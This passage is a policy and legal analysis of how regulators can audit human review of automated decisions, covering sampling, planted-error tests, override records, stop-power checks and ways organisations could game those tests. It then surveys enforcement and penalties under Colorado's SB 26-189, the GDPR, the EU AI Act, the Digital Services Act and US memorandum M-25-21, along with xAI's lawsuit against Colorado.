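Reading finished cases is the slowest and most informative test. The EDPS checklist suggests auditing a fixed share of decision logs, for example 10%, including both favourable and unfavourable outcomes. A fixed share can produce a sample that is too large or too small. Ten percent is 720 files at the benefits agency that finishes 7,200 reviews a quarter, which is more than an auditor needs, but only five at a lender that finishes 50, which is too few to show anything. The auditor should pick files at random from a complete list and decide each case before looking at the reviewer's answer.

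Review times can help the auditor choose additional files to check. Adults read roughly 240 words a minute, so a 20-page file of 6,000 words takes about 25 minutes. A reviewer who upheld a refusal on that file after four minutes may have recognised most of the pages as copies of an earlier application. But if review times don't rise with file length across hundreds of cases, the reviewers probably aren't reading the files.

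Override rates can set an upper limit on how many errors people catch when they approve every decision in advance:

share of errors caught ≤ override rate ÷ software's error rate.

If independent experts find that 8% of the software's decisions are wrong and staff override 2%, the staff catch at most a quarter of the errors, and fewer if some of their overrides are mistakes. A high override rate, like a high reversal rate, proves little about accuracy.

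Planted errors measure detection directly. Suppose an auditor mixes 200 files with known mistakes into the reviewers' work, and they catch 120. The detection rate is 60%, and the usual formula for a 95% confidence interval gives

0.6 ± 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.6 ± 0.07,

or about 53% to 67%. If a regulator required 70%, the team would clearly have failed. If it required 65%, the auditor would need more files.

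The formula assumes each file is an independent test. If ten reviewers each judge 20 of the files and some reviewers are consistently better than others, the true range is wider. With a modest correlation of 0.05 between files judged by the same person, the range is about 51% to 69%.

The test also needs to include sound decisions, because a reviewer who overrode every decision would catch all 200 errors. The EDPS recommends recording both accuracy and speed, and planting anomalies only where this harms neither the people affected nor the operators' performance. The claimants in the files should therefore be invented. At 45 minutes a file, reviewing the 200 files with planted errors would take 150 of the agency's 5,400 reviewer hours in a quarter.

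To check that override records are complete, an auditor can look for missing entries. If a random sample of 300 interventions contains none without a record, the missing share is below about 1% with 95% confidence. If 1% were missing, the chance of drawing 300 complete ones would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049.

The auditor has to draw this sample from a source other than the override log, such as a list of all payments where the final result differs from the software's, because missing entries won't appear in the log. Tessa, Amram and colleagues (2025) propose a similar check for online platforms in *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation*. Regulators would use a platform's own data to reconstruct the records it should have filed, and compare them with those in the public database. Neither method finds refused requests to pause a system, so the auditor would have to search emails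 or question staff in confidence to find them.

The auditor needs to test a stop power by asking whoever is on duty to pause one class of decisions while a harmless test case waits in the queue, and recording when the last automated decision takes effect. If the test case goes through after the pause, the control has stopped new decisions but not queued ones. A few successful trials are weak evidence of reliability. A control that failed 45% of the time would still pass five trials in a row about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05), so the auditor also needs to examine how the control works.

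### How organisations could game the tests

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns tend to break down once policymakers use them for control. Each of these tests could break down in the same way if managers' pay or a company's licence depended on the result.

| Measure | How to game it | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Replies on time | Register requests late, or send replies without reasons | Submit test requests and read the replies |
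| Quality of sampled files | Tidy the files after learning which ones the auditor chose | Copy all the files before choosing |
| Review time against file length | Leave long files open while doing something else | Ask the reviewer the same day about a detail deep in the file |
| Override rate | Reverse trivial or random cases | Have experts decide a sample of the overrides |
| Planted errors caught | Plant obvious errors, or tell staff how to recognise test files | Let the regulator supply files based on real past mistakes |
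| Complete override records | Relabel overrides as "data corrections" | Start from every changed result |
| Time needed to stop the system | Rehearse for an agreed date with the best staff on duty | Arrive unannounced, including at night |

Most of the checks work because the regulator decides what to test and when, but they can become predictable. If reviewers know that the planted errors are usually wrong dates, they will look for wrong dates and may overlook a misread tenancy agreement, so the errors have to vary. A regulator can also reduce the incentive to cheat by using review times and override rates only to choose which files to read, and basing its findings on the files.

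### Enforcers and penalties

The table shows who could act on the results of such tests.

| Law | Main enforcer | Maximum fine | What the affected person can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado Senate Bill 26-189 | Attorney general only | $20,000 per violation | Complain, but not sue under the act |
| GDPR | National data protection authorities | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Complain, or sue for compensation |
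| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | National market surveillance authorities | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Complain |
| EU Digital Services Act, largest platforms | European Commission | 6% of worldwide turnover | Complain, go to a dispute body, or sue for compensation |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Each agency, reporting to the White House budget office | None | Use the agency's own appeal process |

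Colorado's maximum penalty of $20,000 per violation comes from the state's general consumer protection law. The Colorado General Assembly made every violation of the new act a deceptive trade practice under that law, where each affected consumer can count as a separate violation. A company that answered 150 requests late could therefore face penalties of up to $3 million. The affected people can't sue over the lateness, but they keep their existing rights, such as the right to sue for discrimination.

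If the attorney general considers a violation curable, he must notify the company and give it 60 days to correct the violation before bringing an action. He can skip this step for knowing or repeated violations. A company can cure a late review by completing it, but that won't help a tenant who has already had to move out. The attorney general could reasonably treat such a violation as incurable, because the act lets him decide whether a cure is possible.

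The cure period weakens the incentive to hire. A penalty makes breaking the law unprofitable only if

penalty > money saved ÷ chance of having to pay.

If a company saves $60,000 a year by leaving a reviewer's post empty and has a 5% chance each year of paying a penalty, the penalty would need to exceed $1.2 million for the company to lose money on average. If the company expects only a notice for a first violation, its chance of paying is lower and the penalty would need to be higher.

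If a company's own staffing records show that it needs 15 reviewers and employs 14, the attorney general can argue that it knew it would miss deadlines and doesn't deserve a cure period. In October, Crenshaw asked for the rules to limit "knowing" and "repeated" to systemic or uncorrected violations, as opposed to isolated errors. That limit would be fair to an insurer with two late replies in 10,000, but it wouldn't protect a company that was permanently short of staff, because that is a systemic failure.

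Colorado has little money for finding such companies. For the act's first budget year, the legislature gave the state's Department of Law $46,190, assuming the department would need 0.4 of a full-time post, or about 830 working hours a year. Checking 300 interventions at one company, at 15 minutes each, would take 75 of those hours, or 9%.

From January 2028 the attorney general must report each year how many actions he has brought, how many cure periods he has offered and how many companies failed to use them. This duty and the cure period are in the same subsection, which the act repeals on 1 January 2030. Unless the legislature acts, the repeal will end the reports after only two, along with companies' right to a warning.

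### Cases on human review and complaint handling

European data protection authorities have the most experience of enforcing human review. In 2021 Italy's authority fined Foodinho, the Italian subsidiary of the delivery company Glovo, €2.6 million, partly because it had no proper procedure for couriers to obtain human intervention or contest automated decisions. The fine evidently did not solve the problem, because in November 2024 the authority fined the company another €5 million, again partly over automated decisions about couriers.

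In 2025 the Hamburg authority fined a financial company €492,000. Its software had refused credit card applications from people with good credit, and the company hadn't properly explained the refusals when the applicants asked. In August 2026 Uber was fined €825 million in the Netherlands.

Courts can also impose penalties that grow over time. In October 2023 an Amsterdam court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in accumulated penalties because it had not fully complied with the appeal judgment on its automated decisions about drivers. A daily penalty works better than a single fine when a company is just slow to comply, because each further day costs it money.

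Most of these cases concerned reviews or explanations that were missing or plainly inadequate. An authority can show that a company has no appeal procedure by asking the company to produce one. Proving that reviewers spent too little time on each file would take the kind of testing described above, and a complaint from one courier rarely gives an authority enough evidence to start.

The GDPR and the AI Act both let each member state decide whether public bodies can be fined. In a country that doesn't allow such fines, a data protection authority could still order a city to change or stop its housing benefit software. Such an order may be a better remedy than a fine, which taxpayers would ultimately pay.

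Under the Digital Services Act, the largest platforms must pay for an independent audit every year. If the auditor's opinion isn't fully positive, the platform has a month to set out how it will carry out the recommendations, or why it won't. The European Commission can also investigate platforms itself. In October 2025 it found provisionally that Facebook and Instagram did not let users add explanations or evidence to their appeals. If that is right, reviewers saw only what the first moderator had seen. The Commission's first fine under the act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for other breaches, including misleading verification badges and barriers to researchers.

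The AI Act's fines for poor oversight can't apply to high-risk systems before December 2027. Bauer writes that until then, only contracts can settle whether a human fallback is real. Bauer overlooks the GDPR, but the claim is more accurate for systems with enough human involvement to fall outside Article 22 of that law.

### Federal agencies that check themselves

Memorandum M-25-21 lets an agency waive timely human review without outside approval, but the agency must publish a summary of the waiver. An agency must also state publicly if it has no active waivers and has not decided that any presumed high-impact use isn't high-impact. If an agency has published neither summaries nor this statement, the public can see that it has probably broken the rule.

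Outsiders can learn much less about whether agencies follow the practices they haven't waived. Agencies must be ready to show the White House budget office the documentation that was due by April 2026, but the memorandum doesn't require them to publish it. Readers of the published summaries can find out that an agency has waived timely review, but they wouldn't find out if an agency that promised timely review took nine months.

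Agencies can also avoid the practices by calling a system a pilot. The chief AI officer must certify the pilot, and the agency must keep a central record of it. The pilot must be of "limited scale and duration", but the memorandum sets no maximum for either. The memorandum also contains no penalties, so a claimant who waits too long for a review has to rely on other laws, such as those on benefit appeals, or on questions from Congress and inspectors general.

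### When provider and deployer share the stop power

Suppose the vendor runs the city's housing benefit software on its own servers. The software starts double-counting wages, and a duty manager orders a pause at 16:40, but the vendor's support desk has closed and doesn't carry out the order until 9:10 the next morning. Meanwhile, the software suspends another 20 payments.

Under the AI Act, both the city and the vendor may be at fault. If the software had a stop button but the city had trained nobody to use it, the city is mainly to blame. If the only way to stop the software was to phone the vendor, the vendor probably breached Article 14. Timestamps showing when the city ordered the pause and when the software stopped would help considerably in dividing the blame.

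The claimants shouldn't have to work this out. The city made the decisions, so it should restore the payments and then recover the cost from the vendor if the vendor was at fault. A contract can help by fixing a payment in advance for each failure to stop. Bauer shows how large such a payment needs to be. If a customer can prove only some of the failures, it must receive at least

loss ÷ chance of proving the failure

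to be fully compensated on average. With a loss of €10,000 and a 50% chance of proof, that is €20,000. Courts in some countries may refuse to enforce payments well above the actual loss. English courts accept them if they aren't out of all proportion to a legitimate interest, but Bauer knows of no court that has yet recognised keeping human reviewers capable as such an interest.

Colorado's rules on dividing fault apply only to discrimination suits. A court must divide liability between the developer and the deployer according to their relative fault, and the developer is liable only if the deployer used the software as the developer intended or marketed it. A contract can't shift liability for one party's own discrimination to the other. If a court awards a tenant $100,000 and finds the developer 70% at fault, the landlord who deployed the software will normally owe only $30,000. If the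 developer is bankrupt, the tenant may not recover the other $70,000.

The act doesn't divide responsibility for a late or careless review in this way. The deployer owes the review, and the developer must disclose the software's known limitations and supply instructions for human review where applicable. The law firm Ogletree Deakins (2026) reports that during the rulemaking, the attorney general asked how to allocate duties when a deployer relies on a tool that a vendor operates. According to Byte Back (2026), the August draft extended obligations to "midstream" developers. These would presumably include a firm that builds a tenant-screening product on another company's model. Without duties of its own, such a firm could tell the landlord that only the model's maker knows why a score was low, and the maker could reply that it never intended the model for tenants.

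### Overlapping regulators and trade secrets

From December 2027, a European bank that scores loan applicants will answer to its data protection authority under the GDPR and generally to its financial supervisor under the AI Act. A courier whose platform misses the two-week deadline may be able to complain to the data protection authority or the labour inspectorate. Companies worry about two fines for one failure, which EU law restricts but doesn't always prevent. The courier risks each authority waiting for the other to act. Member states could reduce that risk by letting her file with either authority and requiring that authority to forward the complaint within, say, five working days.

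Colorado avoids some duplication by accepting compliance with other laws. A lender's federal notice of a credit refusal can also serve as the notice under the new act if it contains what the act requires. Insurers subject to the state's insurance rules on algorithms count as compliant with the whole act when they do insurance business. Those rules prohibit unfair discrimination, and the legislature let the insurance commissioner add rules on notices and disclosures but didn't mention human review. A driver refused car insurance by software may therefore have no right to human review under either law.

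Most of the tests can be run without access to trade secrets, because they need only dates, outcomes, review times and case files. An auditor can also plant errors without seeing any source code. Trade secrets become a problem when a vendor refuses to tell the deployer's reviewer what drove a score. Colorado's definition of meaningful human review requires the reviewer to understand the principal factors, but it doesn't require anyone to disclose trade secrets. If the vendor claims that the principal factors are a trade secret, the reviewer can't meet the definition. The better reading is that a deployer can't provide a valid review with such software and should buy a different product, because otherwise vendors could remove the right to review by declaring everything secret.

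The EU Court of Justice has found a compromise between trade secrecy and disclosure to the affected person. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held in February 2025 that a company claiming trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the affected person may see. A similar procedure would work for Colorado, where the deployer currently decides what to withhold but must tell the person that it has withheld something.

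### The cost to small firms

Crenshaw complained that the Colorado Department of Law had published no figures on what its rules would cost businesses. He asked for a delay of at least 12 months after the final rules, a grace period, or staged dates that put the most important duties, including human review, first. The department had offered only a statement that it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw objected that the statement doesn't bind the attorney general later and that nobody has defined its terms. He is right, and the uncertainty also affects tenants and job applicants, who can't tell which violations the state will ignore. A new attorney general takes office in January 2027 and may have different priorities.

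Small firms spend little on the reviews themselves. A landlord who refuses three tenants a year with the help of software might spend two or three hours on reviews. Training, record-keeping and legal advice are more expensive, because their costs don't fall much when a firm has fewer cases. A regulator could lower these costs by publishing a free course and a standard review form.

Statistical tests don't suit such firms. If an auditor plants ten errors and a reviewer catches six, the detection rate is again 60%, but the 95% range runs from about 26% to 88%, which is too wide to be useful. An inspector can read all three of the landlord's files instead. Fines can also take a firm's size into account. For small and medium-sized firms, the AI Act uses the lower of its two limits, so a company with a turnover of €2 million could pay at most €60,000 for breaching the oversight rules.

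### xAI's suit in Colorado

Colorado's attorney general can't yet enforce the state's rules, even where they are clear. On 9 April 2026, Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued to block the state's 2024 AI act. The company argued that the act violated free speech, equal protection and other constitutional guarantees (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *xAI v. Weiser*). The US Justice Department joined the case on 24 April, its first intervention against a state AI law (Axios, *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026).

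Colorado's attorney general agreed not to begin enforcement or investigations under the 2024 act for violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. A magistrate judge confirmed this agreement in the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026). The order isn't limited to xAI, and it also covers any law that replaced the act in the same legislative session, as Senate Bill 26-189 did.

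xAI has 28 days from the final adoption of the rules to make its request. Davis Wright Tremaine put the deadline at 11 June, counting from the new statute, but the order counts from the rules that implement it. If the adoption on 19 November started the period, the deadline is 17 December 2026. The docket listed no such request by 16 November.

The new act takes effect on 1 January, but the protection from enforcement could last much longer. Suppose a landlord ignores a tenant's request for review in January and the court rules on 1 March 2027. The attorney general could not act against the landlord over violations up to 15 March, and nobody else can enforce the act. If the landlord still hadn't reviewed the case on 16 March, the attorney general could argue that the violation had continued past the protected period.

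Much of the original case no longer applies. The 2024 act required companies to take reasonable care against "algorithmic discrimination", with an exception for efforts to increase diversity. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* explains that the Justice Department saw this as compelling discrimination. Senate Bill 26-189 contains neither the duty nor the exception. xAI could still argue that requiring developers to describe their software's limitations and harmful uses compels speech, though courts are often more tolerant of requirements to disclose plain facts about a product. The right to human review is harder to attack on that ground because it mainly regulates what deployers do. A court could strike down the developers' disclosure requirements and leave the right to review in place.

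xAI has also lost early rounds elsewhere. A court refused to suspend California's law on disclosing training data, and xAI appealed. In September 2026 a Minnesota court refused to suspend a ban on AI tools that create fake nude images, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and hadn't shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI appealed that decision too. The objection about delay would carry less weight in Colorado, where the court itself told xAI to wait for the rules.

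### Federal pre-emption

Congress can override, or "pre-empt", state laws, but the president can't do so by executive order alone, so the Trump administration has used lawsuits and proposals. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026) links the Justice Department's intervention in the Colorado lawsuit to a December 2025 executive order, which set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and to a March 2026 legislative framework. Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026) reports that a further federal proposal in July singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed.

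Congress has not passed a general law displacing state rules on automated decisions, and the effect of such a law on human review would depend on its wording. A law that barred states from changing what AI systems may output would probably leave Colorado's right to review in place, because a reviewer can reject a score without anyone altering the software. A law that displaced all state regulation of AI could remove both that right and California's right to appeal. The 72-hour limit for urgent Medicare Advantage requests and the 30-day limit for credit disputes would still apply, because both are federal rules.
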